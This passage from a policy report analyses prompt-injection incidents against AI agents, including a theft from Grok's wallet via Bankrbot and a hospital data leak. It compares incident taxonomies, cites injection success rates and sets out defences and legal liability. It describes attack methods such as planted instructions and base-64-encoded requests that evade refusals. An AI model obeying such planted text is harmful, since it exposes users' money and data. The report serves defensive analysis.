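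None of those sources comes from computer security, and three of them were built for purposes in which an attacker is at most a side issue. A product recall, for example, usually concerns a faulty product and the firm that sold it. This helps explain why the framework treats the attacker mainly as a type of cause. According to Sidhu and colleagues, reporters state whether the AI system was a direct cause or a contributing factor, and can choose from categories such as overreliance, human error and intentional misuse. They can also describe failures in the data, model or wider system, and note whether several AI systems interacted, which is useful for a case like the Grok theft. The "intentional misuse" category usefully records that somebody meant to do harm, but it doesn't distinguish a gang misusing its own agents from a stranger misusing a hospital's agents.

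### Actor, action, asset, attribute

VERIS (Vocabulary for Event Recording and Incident Sharing) is the framework behind Verizon's annual Data Breach Investigations Report (DBIR). The latest edition covers more than 31,000 security incidents, according to Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026). Analysts describe each incident under four headings. The *actor* is whoever was behind it, and may be external, internal or a partner (a supplier or other firm that does business with the victim). The *action* is what the actor did, such as hacking or installing malware. The *asset* is what the action affected, such as a server. The *attribute* is the property the asset lost, which may be confidentiality, integrity or availability.

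In the hospital example, the actor is external, the assets are the assistant and the patient's file, and the file has lost its confidentiality. The analyst doesn't have to choose between the stranger and the assistant, because the stranger goes under actors and the assistant under assets. If nobody can identify the stranger, the analyst can still enter an external actor, or an unknown actor if the person might have been an insider.

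VERIS also avoids treating the AI system as a culprit. In *VERIS Actors* (2024), Verizon's analysts joked that they would not be adding "Evil AGI" (artificial general intelligence) to the list of actors, although the external category includes God and random chance. Leaving AI off the list seems right when an outsider has manipulated an agent, because the outsider formed the plan. It will work less well if agents often cause damage without anyone attacking them.

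The action heading fits less well. Verizon defines a social attack as one that influences human behaviour, whereas prompt injection often uses similar persuasion on a machine. Hacking is the closest of the other categories, but an analyst would need to explain in the notes that the attacker had simply asked the AI system, as the people who hijacked Instagram accounts did.

### The careless company in VERIS

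The Queensland Government's *Vocabulary for event recording and incident sharing framework overview* explains to its agencies that a VERIS incident may have several actors, including some who only contributed to it. But according to a classification note in VERIS's *Threat Actors* (2014), analysts should leave out anyone whose only role was a contributory error, such as an employee who misconfigures an application that somebody else later breaks into. They should include an employee whose inappropriate behaviour, such as violating policy, made the breach possible.

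Under this rule, whether Bankr's programmers count as actors in the record depends on why the rewritten agent lacked the block on Grok's posts, although the effect on the wallet was the same either way. If they forgot the block, they made a contributory error and are not actors, but they probably are actors if they knowingly removed it against the company's own rules.

A similar rule applies to suppliers. An attacker can go through a partner's systems, but the partner becomes an actor only if it initiates the incident. Verizon's *2026 DBIR* (2026) shows how much this leaves out of the actor field. External actors account for 88% of the threat actors in its breaches, and partners for very few. Yet third parties had some involvement in 48% of breaches, up from 30% a year earlier. Verizon has to count them with a separate measure, which covers three relationships:

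- A vendor supplies software with a flaw or a hidden back door, and the attacker uses it to get into the customer's own systems.
- A vendor stores the customer's data, and the attacker takes it from there.
- A vendor has a connection to the customer's systems, and the attacker breaks into the vendor first and then moves across.

The hospital's software firm belongs to the first group if its assistant lacked adequate defences. Bankr is harder to place because custody of the wallet is disputed and it isn't clear that xAI ever had a business relationship with Bankr.

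This measure captures involvement, not fault. Verizon found that many of the cloud incidents in the news resulted from weak authentication or excessive permissions, and that customers are usually responsible for these settings. Integrators and deployers of AI agents face the same problem when they decide what an agent may do. A record that listed only "third party involved" could therefore lead readers to blame the wrong company.

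VERIS has two other limits. First, analysts normally code an incident from the standpoint of one victim. Verizon's *This Framework Ain't Big Enough for the Both of Us* describes how researchers split an attack with two victims into linked entries so that each entry points to the right precaution. Someone must then decide who the victims are, which is unsettled in the Grok theft. Second, VERIS 1.3.2 doesn't capture the order of events, although its maintainers are considering this for version 2.0. An entry could list both Grok and Bankrbot as assets but couldn't show that Grok's reply came first and triggered Bankrbot.

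### Factors, and the logs that would confirm them

The framework from Ezell and colleagues is the only one of these schemes designed for AI agents. It borrows from accident investigation in fields such as aviation, where investigators look for a chain of causes from a company's practices to an individual's error. An investigator can list several causes in each of three categories.

*System factors* are built into the agent and stay the same from one use to the next. They include training data, learning methods, standing instructions and scaffolding (the software that passes text and commands between the model and its tools). *Contextual factors* are specific to the situation, namely the task, the available tools and the information the agent encounters. *Cognitive errors* are visible failures to notice something, understand it, choose well or carry out an action properly. Ezell and colleagues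 use this term only for analysis and don't assume that agents have minds like people's.

Their main illustration is a prompt injection that makes an agent send a user's sensitive information to a third party. Inadequate filtering of the agent's input is a system factor, and the web pages with malicious text are a contextual factor. One party can address the first by improving the filter, and another can address the second by blocking the agent from visiting suspicious sites. The agent's failure to recognise the text as hostile would be a cognitive error. They put encoded requests under failures of understanding. Some models refuse a harmful request in plain English but comply when it is written in base-64, which represents data as letters and digits, and Morse code could work the same way.

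Each of these explanations is a hypothesis, and Ezell and colleagues specify the records needed to test it. Records of the text that reached the agent would show whether a page or email contained an injection. Logs from the scaffolding would show whether a filter examined that text and what result it returned, and change logs would show whether a recent update had weakened the filter. The model's reasoning trace, the working it writes out before answering, could help establish whether it treated the injected text as its user's request. However, these traces don't always reflect how the model reached its answer.

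Settling two disputed points in the Grok theft requires these records, but the public doesn't have them. The user's prompt would settle what the attacker asked Grok to do, and Bankr's change log might show whether its programmers had removed the block on purpose.

Ezell and colleagues had the same problem when they applied their framework to EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let hidden instructions in an email extract private data. They could not tell from the public advisories whether Copilot had failed to distinguish the instructions from its user's requests or had recognised them and complied anyway, two failures that require different fixes.

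Keeping such records reduces privacy, and companies delete many of them early. In 2025, Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, or for up to two years if it detected a violation of its rules. Meta discovered the Instagram hijackings 44 days after the breach began, so a 30-day limit would have erased the records of the first ones. Ezell and colleagues suggest longer storage for agents with riskier powers, such as access to accounts that can spend money, and a bot that signs cryptocurrency transfers would fit that description.

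The framework's main weakness for dividing responsibility is that its categories mix factors controlled by different parties. System factors include both the developer's training and the integrator's scaffolding, and contextual factors include both the outsider's message and the integrator's decision to give the agent a powerful tool. An investigator who used only the three categories would know what went wrong but not who could have prevented it. Recording which party controlled each factor would mostly fix this and would take little extra work once the factors were known.

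### The Grok theft under each scheme

The table shows how the theft from Grok's wallet could be coded under all of these schemes. Only the OECD monitor's row reproduces a published coding. The others are unofficial applications of the published definitions, and another coder could reasonably disagree with several of them. The VERIS row is coded from Bankr's standpoint, on the assumption that its programmers left out the block by mistake.

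| Scheme | Coding of the theft | What the coding loses |
|---|---|---|
| MIT causal taxonomy | Human; intentional; post-deployment | Whether the human ran the AI or tricked it; Bankr's omission |
| CSET harm framework | Tangible financial loss that occurred, directly linked to Bankrbot | How the attacker caused it; Grok's part |
| GMF | Goals: conversation and trading. Technology: language models. Potential failure: acting on untrusted text | The attacker; the membership token |
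| OECD reporting framework | AI as direct cause; intentional misuse; system-level failure; several systems interacting | Whose system the attacker misused |
| OECD monitor (published) | Economic and reputational harm to consumers; robustness, security and safety concerns | The attacker, outside the title and prose; Bankr's omission |
| VERIS | External actor; hacking; Bankrbot and the wallet; loss of integrity | Bankr's omission; the order in which the two bots acted |
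| Ezell and colleagues | System: no block on Grok's posts. Contextual: the attacker's message and the token's transfer powers. Cognitive: Bankrbot took a translation for a request | Which party controlled each factor |

Choosing "human" in the first row was a close decision. The OECD monitor describes the AI system's role as "pivotal" and attributes the harm directly to its malfunction, so a coder who relied on that text would presumably enter "AI, unintentional", and the same theft would count as an accident. A reader comparing the two codings could easily think the coders disagreed about the facts, when they had only chosen different parties for the same field.

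Under VERIS, the theft would be an incident but not a breach, because a breach requires confirmed disclosure of data and the thief took only tokens. It would therefore not be counted among the 22,000 or so breaches that Verizon uses to calculate most of its percentages. Anyone who used those percentages to judge how often outsiders manipulate AI agents would miss thefts of this kind.

### Several taxonomies at once

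Sidhu and colleagues reviewed how regulators and independent groups define, classify, monitor and report AI incidents, and found the schemes inconsistent at nearly every stage. They think conflicting definitions cause real trouble and must eventually be reconciled, because a definition can determine what a company must report. They consider differences between taxonomies safer, because taxonomies describe different aspects of an incident. GMF and MIT's causal taxonomy cover why an incident happened, while CSET's framework and MIT's domain taxonomy cover the harm. The AIID hosts several taxonomies on the assumption that reasonable people may classify the same incident differently.

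The table partly supports this argument. CSET's framework doesn't need an attacker field if another scheme supplies one, and VERIS doesn't need to cover technical causes if GMF is also used. But adding other taxonomies doesn't clarify whose intent MIT's intent value records. Sidhu and colleagues also ask whether categories designed for possible risks can describe incidents that have already happened. The MIT fields suggest that this is difficult. Someone writing about a future risk can reasonably name one main cause, but an actual incident usually has several, and an investigator needs to distinguish them.

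Someone also has to code the incidents, and it is unclear who will. Sidhu and colleagues report that no taxonomy covers the whole AIID, and Krawczyk and colleagues found that most entries have only the core details, with the optional classifications filled in inconsistently. A search on an optional field will miss every incident that nobody has coded, so the benefits of having several taxonomies are so far mostly theoretical.

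A combination of two schemes would describe attacks by outsiders fairly well. An editor could take the actor field from VERIS and the list of factors from Ezell and colleagues, then record which company controlled each factor. The Grok record would then list an external attacker, show that Bankr controlled the missing block, and leave xAI's part open until someone produced the original prompt. Editors could do much of this from news reports. The rest depends on logs that xAI and Bankr hold, which the editors of a public database cannot force them to release.

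## Who could have stopped the attack, the model developer or the integrator?

Several companies' precautions usually have to fail before an outsider's text can make an AI agent do harm. The developer trains the model to ignore strangers' instructions, the integrator decides what the agent could do if it followed them anyway, and the deployer chooses the settings and watches for trouble. Security specialists generally accept this division of labour but disagree about how far each company may rely on the others. The answer depends on how often current models still follow planted instructions and how burdensome the other precautions are.

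### What each party controls

The developer can train the model itself to rank a company's instructions above a stranger's. It can also run classifiers, which are models trained to recognise known attacks, on the text going in and out. Some classifiers also check the model's internal activity, which customers of a closed model can't access.

The integrator decides which tools the agent has and which accounts and files they can reach. It also decides whether the component that reads strangers' text can also act, when a person must confirm an action, and what the logs record. In the hospital example, the software firm could have blocked the assistant from sending patient files to outside addresses. If the firm had made that block an optional setting, the hospital, as deployer, could have switched it on. The hospital also chooses whose mailboxes the assistant can read and whether anyone reviews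 what it does.

*Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are large AI developers, makes a similar division. It distinguishes probabilistic controls, such as training and classifiers, which work most of the time, from deterministic controls, such as a fixed limit on where an agent can send data, which work the same way every time. An injection that does little damage when an agent is tightly confined could leak a company's data if the agent has broad access to files and stored passwords. Roughly, then, developers have the most influence over how often attacks succeed, and integrators have the most influence over how much damage a successful attack does.

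The Forum calls agent security a shared responsibility and lists developers, deployers, suppliers of tools and harnesses (its word for scaffolding), third parties such as websites and merchants, and users. It doesn't list integrators separately, so the firm that built the hospital's assistant could count as a developer, a harness supplier or a deployer. The brief is a decent checklist of what each party can do, but it doesn't cover who is responsible for the loss when one of them fails to do it. The Forum is an association of developers and had little reason to allocate blame.

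Asking users to confirm each important action is a safeguard that passes work, and arguably blame, to them. The Frontier Model Forum worries that people will ignore these requests or click through them, creating an illusion of oversight, and that nobody can review every output when many agents work in parallel. An integrator that also requires approval for every trivial step probably makes approval of the important ones less reliable.

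### How often do injections succeed?

Developers publish injection rates in system cards, which describe their tests of a new model. The oldest figures in the table, from February 2026, are for Claude Opus 4.6 and come from VentureBeat's coverage of its card. Those for later Claude models come from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* and from Digital Applied (2026), an agency that reviewed the card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, gives OpenAI's figures as the share of attacks that failed. The table shows them converted to the share that succeeded.

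| Model | Test | Attacks that succeeded | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding in a constrained environment | 0% over 200 attempts | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer through its screen | 17.8% on a single attempt; 78.6% by the 200th (57.1% with added safeguards) | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 | Coding, against attackers who adapt; 200 attempts per scenario | 2.09% and 0.41% | Digital Applied |
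| Claude Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 | General test by the security firm Gray Swan, 15 attempts | 5.5% and 2.0% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browsing the web, 129 scenarios | 0% | The Decoder |
| GPT-6 Sol | Direct and indirect injection | 0.01% and 2.87% | Cross |

Attack success rates have fallen a long way since February, but the setting still matters as much as the model. Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in a coding environment but gave way in most cases when it operated a computer through its screen. Its successor, Opus 4.8, did worse on coding, presumably because the later test was harder. These figures don't allow comparisons between companies, because each developer chose its own attacks. The two figures for GPT-6 Sol are more comparable, and they differ by a factor of almost 300. An outsider who plants text in an email faces a much weaker defence than one who talks to the model.

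The Opus 4.6 results are out of date as a measure of current models, but they are the best of these figures for showing how repeated attempts affect an attacker's chance of success. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts would be 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With *p* at 17.8%, an attacker would have a 98% chance of succeeding within 20 attempts. The actual figure after 200 attempts was 78.6%, so the attempts are not independent. In some cases all 200 attempts failed, while in others one presumably succeeded early.

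By the same formula, a rate of 2.87% would give an attacker an even chance of at least one success in 24 attempts. That chance would be lower if the attack could never work in some cases, and higher if the attacker learned from each failure. An attacker may also need only one success. Text that works on one customer's agent has a good chance of working on another's if both use the same model in the same way.

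*FrontierBreach*, an outside test by the security company PromptArmor, still found successful attacks against leading models from every provider. PromptArmor gave the models long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy, and checked whether an attacker could steal data, install ransomware or manipulate the system. The company sells protection against such attacks and designed the test to find successful ones, so the result is better evidence that they remain possible than that they are common.

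Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, is the newest Claude card in this group. Anthropic reports that Opus 5.5 matched or beat Opus 5 on every injection test the company published. However, it warns that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions, and that the model refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of those compared in its agent tests. Resisting planted text and refusing a user's harmful request are different skills, so a model can improve at one while getting worse at the other.

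### Can developers eliminate the weakness?

Opus 5's record of no successful attacks in 129 trials is impressive, but a true success rate of up to 2.3% would still be consistent with it at the usual 95% confidence level. That calculation assumes that the trials were independent and that real attackers resemble the testers. According to The Decoder, Anthropic describes Opus 5 as nearly immune in Anthropic's own software, so an integrator that connects the model to different tools can't assume the same result.

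Attackers who adapt to a particular defence can succeed much more often than a standard test suggests. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 published defences against prompt injection and related attacks. The reported attack success rates for most of these defences were near zero, but when the researchers adapted their methods to each one, they got past most of them more than 90% of the time. Those defences protected older models, and the newer system cards do include tests with adaptive attackers, but a developer's testers still have less time and less to gain than real attackers.

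The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) doubts that developers can ever fully prevent prompt injection. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post, NCSC technical director David C compares it with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a website form and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by fixing in advance which part of a query is the command, but they can't do this with a language model. He therefore calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies and distrusts any product that promises to stop prompt injection. OpenAI admitted the same month that the problem may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder.

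Both statements came before most of the improvements in the table. The lower rates give reason to doubt David C's fear that injection could cause a wave of breaches like the one SQL injection caused, at least for users of the best models. They weaken his argument about architecture much less, because training still only makes models less likely to obey planted text. He tells designers to assume that an attacker can directly use every tool the model can, and to look for another technology if they couldn't tolerate the result. A 2% failure rate may be fine for an assistant that sorts newsletters, but it is hard to accept for one that controls a customer's savings.

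### Separating the reader from the actor

David C recommends safeguards that don't depend on the model. One principle he likes, from an exchange on X between Willison and Baibhav Bista, is that when a model processes someone's text, its privileges should drop to that person's. A model reading a stranger's email could then do only what the stranger could do, which is very little. The Record reports that David C highlighted one solution, apparently this one, whose author acknowledged that it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents".

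CaMeL, which researchers at Google and ETH Zurich designed to give up less, divides the work between two language models. The first receives only the user's request and turns it into a short program in a restricted version of Python. The second reads untrusted text and extracts the values the program needs, but it has no tools. An interpreter made of ordinary code runs the program and tracks where each value came from. Before any action, the interpreter checks those origins against security policies.

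Suppose a user tells a wallet agent to pay the invoice that a supplier emailed. The first model writes a program that finds the email, uses the second model to extract the amount and address, and makes the payment. Instructions that a thief hid in the invoice can't add a step to the program, because the first model never reads them. They could still make the second model return the thief's address. But the interpreter records that the address came from an email, so a policy that allows payments only to saved addresses would stop the transfer or refer it to the user.

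The Frontier Model Forum points out that this protection is deterministic, because the interpreter enforces the policies when the program runs and doesn't have to recognise an attack. CaMeL's designers, Debenedetti and colleagues, tested it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025) on AgentDojo, a benchmark of everyday tasks such as handling email and making bank transfers. CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with its security guarantee in force, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. It also needed more than twice as many tokens, which makes it slower and more expensive to run.

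Losing about one in twelve of the tasks the agent could otherwise do seems acceptable to protect a wallet or a patient record. But the guarantee covers only what the agent does, so planted text can still put a lie into a summary that a person then believes. Some requests also hardly fit the design. If a user says "do whatever this email asks", the first model can't write a program without knowing what the email says.

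CaMeL also needs sensible policies, and it treats the user's request as genuine. Bankr assumed that Grok's public replies were the wallet owner's requests. If CaMeL had been set up with the same assumption, it would have carried out the thief's order. Only the integrator could have corrected that assumption.

### Two views of who should carry the burden

On one view, no model can secure itself, so integrators must limit what agents can do. Willison recommends running unattended coding agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment with restricted network access, and keeping passwords and access keys out of it. He discusses a case from August 2026 in which the classifier supervising Claude's commands allowed malware to start on Claude's machine. Claude noticed the malware, but the classifier blocked its command to stop it. Willison concedes that this wasn't a classic prompt injection, because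 the model never followed the attacker's instructions. But the case suggests that using one AI component to supervise another can introduce new failures.

The Frontier Model Forum describes a rule that no agent should combine access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside world. Some practitioners call this combination the "lethal trifecta", and it makes an agent especially dangerous. To follow the rule, an email assistant could read only messages from trusted senders, for example, or send mail only to approved recipients. The trifecta concerns data theft, and the rule needs to be stricter for a wallet agent, which is dangerous whenever it can make payments and is exposed to untrusted content.

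*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that a group of more than 20 industry leaders, officials and experts ranked frameworks for managing agents' permissions third in importance for the whole field of AI security. One of the paper's authors co-founded a company that develops tools for overseeing agents, a conflict of interest that the paper discloses.

The opposing view is that integrators cannot carry the main burden because they can neither inspect nor repair the model. They usually rent access to it and have to rely on what the developer publishes, which can be difficult even for careful readers. In the June system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic called Mythos 5 broadly comparable to two earlier models in resisting attacks and noted that it had the best score yet on Gray Swan's injection benchmark. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system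 card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes researchers who found that the model and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking injections, and that Anthropic had reported this quietly beneath a reassuring headline.

These accounts can both be accurate. Anthropic also says that Mythos 5 scored between the two earlier models on coding and computer-use safety tests, so an integrator that switched to it because of the Gray Swan result could have ended up with a weaker defence for its own product. Simula reports comparable regressions in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5, so changing supplier wouldn't necessarily have helped.

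Expert opinion gives some support for holding developers responsible. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 AI experts using the Delphi method, in which people give anonymous ratings, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers. Over three rounds between September and November 2025, the experts rated how responsible seven kinds of party were for 24 AI risks, from 1 (not at all responsible) to 5 (primarily responsible). Developers of general-purpose models had a median rating of 4 or 5 on nearly every risk, as did governments, regulators and standards bodies. Members of the public affected by AI had 2 or 3 on most, and deployers came in between, with moderate to high responsibility for many of the risks.

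One expert wanted the emphasis on "upstream" companies and compared them to social media platforms, which the expert thought should answer for misinformation more than the people who share it. Saeri and colleagues add that one model can enable many kinds of harm, so a precaution at the model can reduce many risks at once. They think action by deployers or users would come too late or on too small a scale for the most severe risks.

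That reasoning is much stronger for a model that helps someone make a weapon than for a wallet agent, because an integrator can easily limit what the agent spends, but nobody can control how knowledge is used once a model has revealed it. The study includes attacks on AI systems among its 24 risks, and 103 of the experts claimed expertise in them. But it has no category for integrators, who could count as specialised developers or deployers, so we can't use the ratings to choose between the two companies here.

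The study's ratings are also broader than either view requires. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that each rating combines a party's obligation to act, its ability to act and its causal influence. A developer could get a 5 because it caused the problem, because it has the best engineers or because it ought to take the lead. They also judged that disagreement about responsibility was largely about values, so more evidence wouldn't necessarily resolve it.

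Their warning about shared responsibility is probably more useful than the scores. Several parties can back one another up, but they can also create an "accountability sink", in which nobody performs a duty that everyone shares. An integrator might rely on the model and skip permission limits because the system card shows a rate near zero, while the developer relies on integrators to add those limits because the rate isn't quite zero.

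Much of the disagreement between the two views arises because people have different products in mind. A wallet agent or a hospital assistant can take only a few dangerous actions, so its integrator can restrict just those. A general browsing assistant has no such short list, because people want it to read unfamiliar pages and act on what it finds there. Its integrator can isolate it and withhold passwords, but too many restrictions would defeat its purpose. Customers of such products therefore depend heavily on how often the developer's model resists manipulation, whatever the integrator does.

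### What the contracts say

Developers' terms of service place most of the risk on customers. In 2025, OpenAI's and Anthropic's standard business terms made the customer responsible for deciding whether the model's output suited its purpose. They generally capped each side's liability at what the customer had paid over the previous twelve months. Anthropic's terms and guidance for individual users at the time also made users responsible for actions Claude took on their behalf.

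Such a cap can be far smaller than the loss. If an integrator had paid a developer $3,000 in a year and an agent manipulated by prompt injection then lost $174,570, SlowMist's figure for the Grok theft, the integrator could recover at most $3,000. The integrator would first have to show that the developer had broken an obligation, which is difficult when the contract promises no particular level of resistance to injection.

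Developers can reasonably defend these terms. They don't know whether a customer will connect the model to a newsletter or a bank account, so they can't sensibly insure against the resulting harm. Some also tell integrators what to add. According to the security vendor NeuralTrust, Anthropic recommends that companies building on its programming interface supply safeguards comparable to those in its own chatbot, where Opus 5 gets consistently better safety results. But Anthropic describes that difference in terms of how Opus 5 handles harmful requests, which is a separate matter from injection.

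But the contracts are weak evidence of who could have prevented a loss, because developers write them and small customers accept them as they are. They also bind only the parties who agreed to them. The hospital's patient never accepted the laboratory's terms, so a liability cap between the laboratory and the software firm doesn't determine what the patient should be able to recover.

### Who could avoid the loss most cheaply?

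Economists who study law use a test that does not rely on the contract. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued for placing the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. A party that has to bear the losses will take any precaution that costs less than the losses it prevents and skip those that cost more. The test is useful only for comparing people whose behaviour the rule can change. That often excludes an anonymous thief, even though the thief could have avoided the loss most cheaply by not stealing.

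To apply the test to a wallet agent, suppose a service runs 10,000 wallets holding $1,000 each, and every year 500 of its agents read text that a thief has written to make them empty the wallets. If 2% of these injections succeed, ten customers lose their $1,000 each year, for an annual loss of $10,000. The precautions available to each party compare as follows.

- The developer could halve the success rate through further training. That would save this service $5,000 a year, far less than the training would cost. But if 1,000 similar services used the same model, the saving would be $5 million.
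- The integrator could limit payments to new addresses to $100 unless the customer confirms through a separate channel. The annual loss would fall to $1,000, a saving of $9,000, for perhaps a few days' programming and some delay for customers who pay new people.
- The customers could check every payment themselves. This costs the integrator nothing, but 10,000 people would have to stay attentive all year to prevent ten thefts, and many would soon approve payments without reading them.

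In this example, the integrator can prevent large losses at the lowest cost, and its advantage grows with the amount in the wallet. If one wallet held $170,000, thieves would keep trying, and a lower success rate would mostly delay them. The $100 limit would hold no matter how often they tried. Bankr is an even easier case, because it had already written a block on Grok's posts and only needed to keep it.

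The developer can still prevent the attempts that no limit catches, such as a run of $100 thefts across thousands of wallets, more cheaply than the integrator can. Only the developer can correct the model, and it can spread the cost over every customer. But further training can make the model less useful to legitimate users. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 5 on security-related coding tasks, the model refused malicious requests much more reliably than its predecessor but also turned down more legitimate ones.

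Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff refined the test in 1972 to ask which party is best placed to compare the cost of accidents with the cost of avoiding them, and to act on the comparison. The answer therefore depends partly on what each party knows. A wallet company knows how much money is at stake, but to weigh a $100 limit it also needs to know how often the model fails when operating a wallet. If the developer publishes its best benchmark result prominently and a regression quietly, the integrator has to make that decision with the wrong number, which weakens the developer's claim that the integrator should bear the whole loss.

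## What is the outsider legally answerable for?

Calabresi's test often leaves out the thief, but the thief is still the main wrongdoer because nobody else wanted the loss. Existing criminal law probably covers most people who manipulate an AI agent to steal money, though hacking statutes fit some of their methods badly. Prosecutors apparently haven't yet tested those statutes on a prompt injection. Victims often can't find anyone to sue.

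### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

Congress passed the main US hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), in 1984, and courts now apply it to practically any computer connected to the internet. Three of its offences could cover an outsider who manipulates an AI agent:

- *Unauthorized access* means intentionally accessing a computer "without authorization", or exceeding the access one has, and obtaining information from it.
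- *Computer fraud* requires the same kind of access and an intent to defraud, and the offender must obtain something of value.
- *Damage by transmission* means knowingly causing the transmission of a "program, information, code, or command" and so intentionally damaging a computer without authorization.

The Supreme Court narrowed the access offences in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Van Buren, a police officer, had searched a police database to sell the result, and the government argued that he had exceeded his access by using it for an improper purpose. Six justices rejected that reading (Mann, *Diverse six-justice majority rejects broad reading of computer-fraud law*). Under the majority's "gates-up-or-down" test, a person exceeds their access by entering a part of a computer that is off limits to them, not by misusing a part they may enter.

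*Van Buren* is unlikely to help the people who hijacked Instagram accounts. The Department of Justice's *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act* policy, which guides federal prosecutors, allows charges against someone who is authorised to use only their own account on a service but enters another person's. Under the policy, a security measure need not have worked, because the technology often "permits" the illegal access. Meta's faulty email check is therefore no defence for anyone who knew the account belonged to someone else.

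Lawyers disagree more about users who use prompts to get a chatbot to break its content rules. Kilovaty (2024), in *When Manipulating AI Is a Crime*, argues that those rules are a barrier built in code and that getting around them is unauthorized access. He compares it to SQL injection, which Orin Kerr, a scholar of computer crime, considers illegal. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) argues instead that these users merely ask questions the model turns out to answer, without faking a password or bypassing a real restriction.

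The second view seems better where the user gets only a forbidden recipe, because nobody else's data is involved. Albert, Penney and Siva Kumar, in *Ignore Safety Directions. Violate the CFAA?*, think the answer is less certain when a prompt extracts something confidential, such as private training data. The answer then depends on whether a court would regard the model as a separate "area" from the box where users type. They compare the user to a thief who stands outside a closed door and fools somebody inside into revealing a secret, and so learns it without entering the house.

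### Text on the attacker's own page

Suppose a stranger publishes a web page about drug doses that contains hidden instructions. A hospital's AI assistant reads the page and sends a patient's file to the stranger, who has never contacted the hospital or touched its computers. Khanna, in *Ignore Prior Instructions*, an article in the *Cornell Policy Review*, argues that such an attack falls between the offences in the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). The attacker writes only on their own page and never enters a restricted system. The assistant does enter one, but it has permission to do so and has no criminal intent. The damage offence doesn't require access, but Khanna doubts that ordinary language counts as a "command", or that the attacker causes a transmission when the assistant decides for itself what to do.

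Khanna wrote the article as an undergraduate, but Albert and colleagues, who specialise in technology law, identify much the same difficulties. They point out that the person who sends the agent to the page may be an innocent user who does not know what is on it.

Prosecutors would struggle to show that the stranger "accessed" the hospital's records, and this is probably a bigger obstacle than *Van Buren*. That case concerned an insider who had permission to use the database, whereas the stranger may not open the records under any circumstances. Prosecutors could turn to section 2 of Title 18, a general federal statute that punishes anyone who wilfully causes an act that would be a crime if they did it themselves. The relevant intent would then be the stranger's own. Albert and colleagues consider a similar theory, which treats the user as a conduit, but they call it novel and are not sure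 a court would accept it. Courts also tend to resolve real ambiguity in a criminal statute in the defendant's favour.

Automation alone doesn't protect an attacker from liability. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), an appeals court upheld the conviction of a man whose self-replicating program had spread through university, government and military computers without further direction from him (Ballard Spahr, 2026). Unlike a web page, however, Morris's program entered those computers.

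A recent civil case also weakens Khanna's assumption that an agent with its user's permission passes every gate legitimately. Amazon sued Perplexity over Comet, a browser whose AI agent shops from inside customers' Amazon accounts. On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney found that Amazon would probably win under the CFAA and granted a preliminary injunction, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law by Accessing Amazon* (2026). The customers' consent did not defeat Amazon's claim at that stage. The case applies only indirectly, because Comet was doing what its users wanted. Mondaq described the appeal as still pending in May.

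### Damage without access

The damage offence is more promising for prosecutors. *Prosecuting Computer Crimes* (2015), the Department of Justice's manual for federal prosecutors, explains that the offence can apply to someone who has never accessed the victim's system and that the attacker need not send the harmful code directly. In one case the manual cites, a programmer hid code in his employer's software. The code lay dormant for four months, then disabled several hundred handheld computers. The court held that he had caused the code's transmission.

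It also seems wrong to exclude English sentences from "commands" when people instruct an agent in English. Bankrbot's users can request a transfer only in English. Albert and colleagues cite a court that defined the statutory terms as, roughly, anything one can send to a computer to make it do something. They also describe a 2008 hearing that points the other way, about students who planned a conference talk on how to ride Boston's subway for free. The judge doubted that publishing information to an audience was a "transmission" under the statute. A public web page looks more like that talk than an email to the hospital does.

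The offence also requires damage, which under the CFAA means leaving data, software or a computer system corrupted or harder to use. If planted text makes an agent delete files, the deletion would easily qualify. Courts have generally held that disclosing information alone is not damage, so the leak of the patient's file probably falls outside this offence.

The Grok theft is a closer case. The manual treats changing entries in a bank's database as damage, but the blockchain recorded a valid transfer, as its designers intended. Prosecutors could also cite *United States v. Middleton*, in which part of the damage was that a user had increased his own permissions without authorization. The attacker reportedly sent the membership token to widen the wallet's powers. The defence could reply that Bankr's system gave those powers to anyone who held the token.

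Khanna is therefore largely right about stolen information, at least when the attacker only publishes text and waits. He is less persuasive about sabotage, and he leaves out the laws most useful against theft of money.

### Fraud, theft and extortion

Wire fraud is a scheme to obtain money or property by deception, using electronic communications across state or national borders. It requires no access to a computer. The Department of Justice's manual gives the maximum sentence as 20 years, or 30 if the fraud affects a financial institution, compared with five for a first offence of computer fraud. *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning* (2018) predicted that people who attacked machine-learning systems would face wire fraud charges as well as hacking charges.

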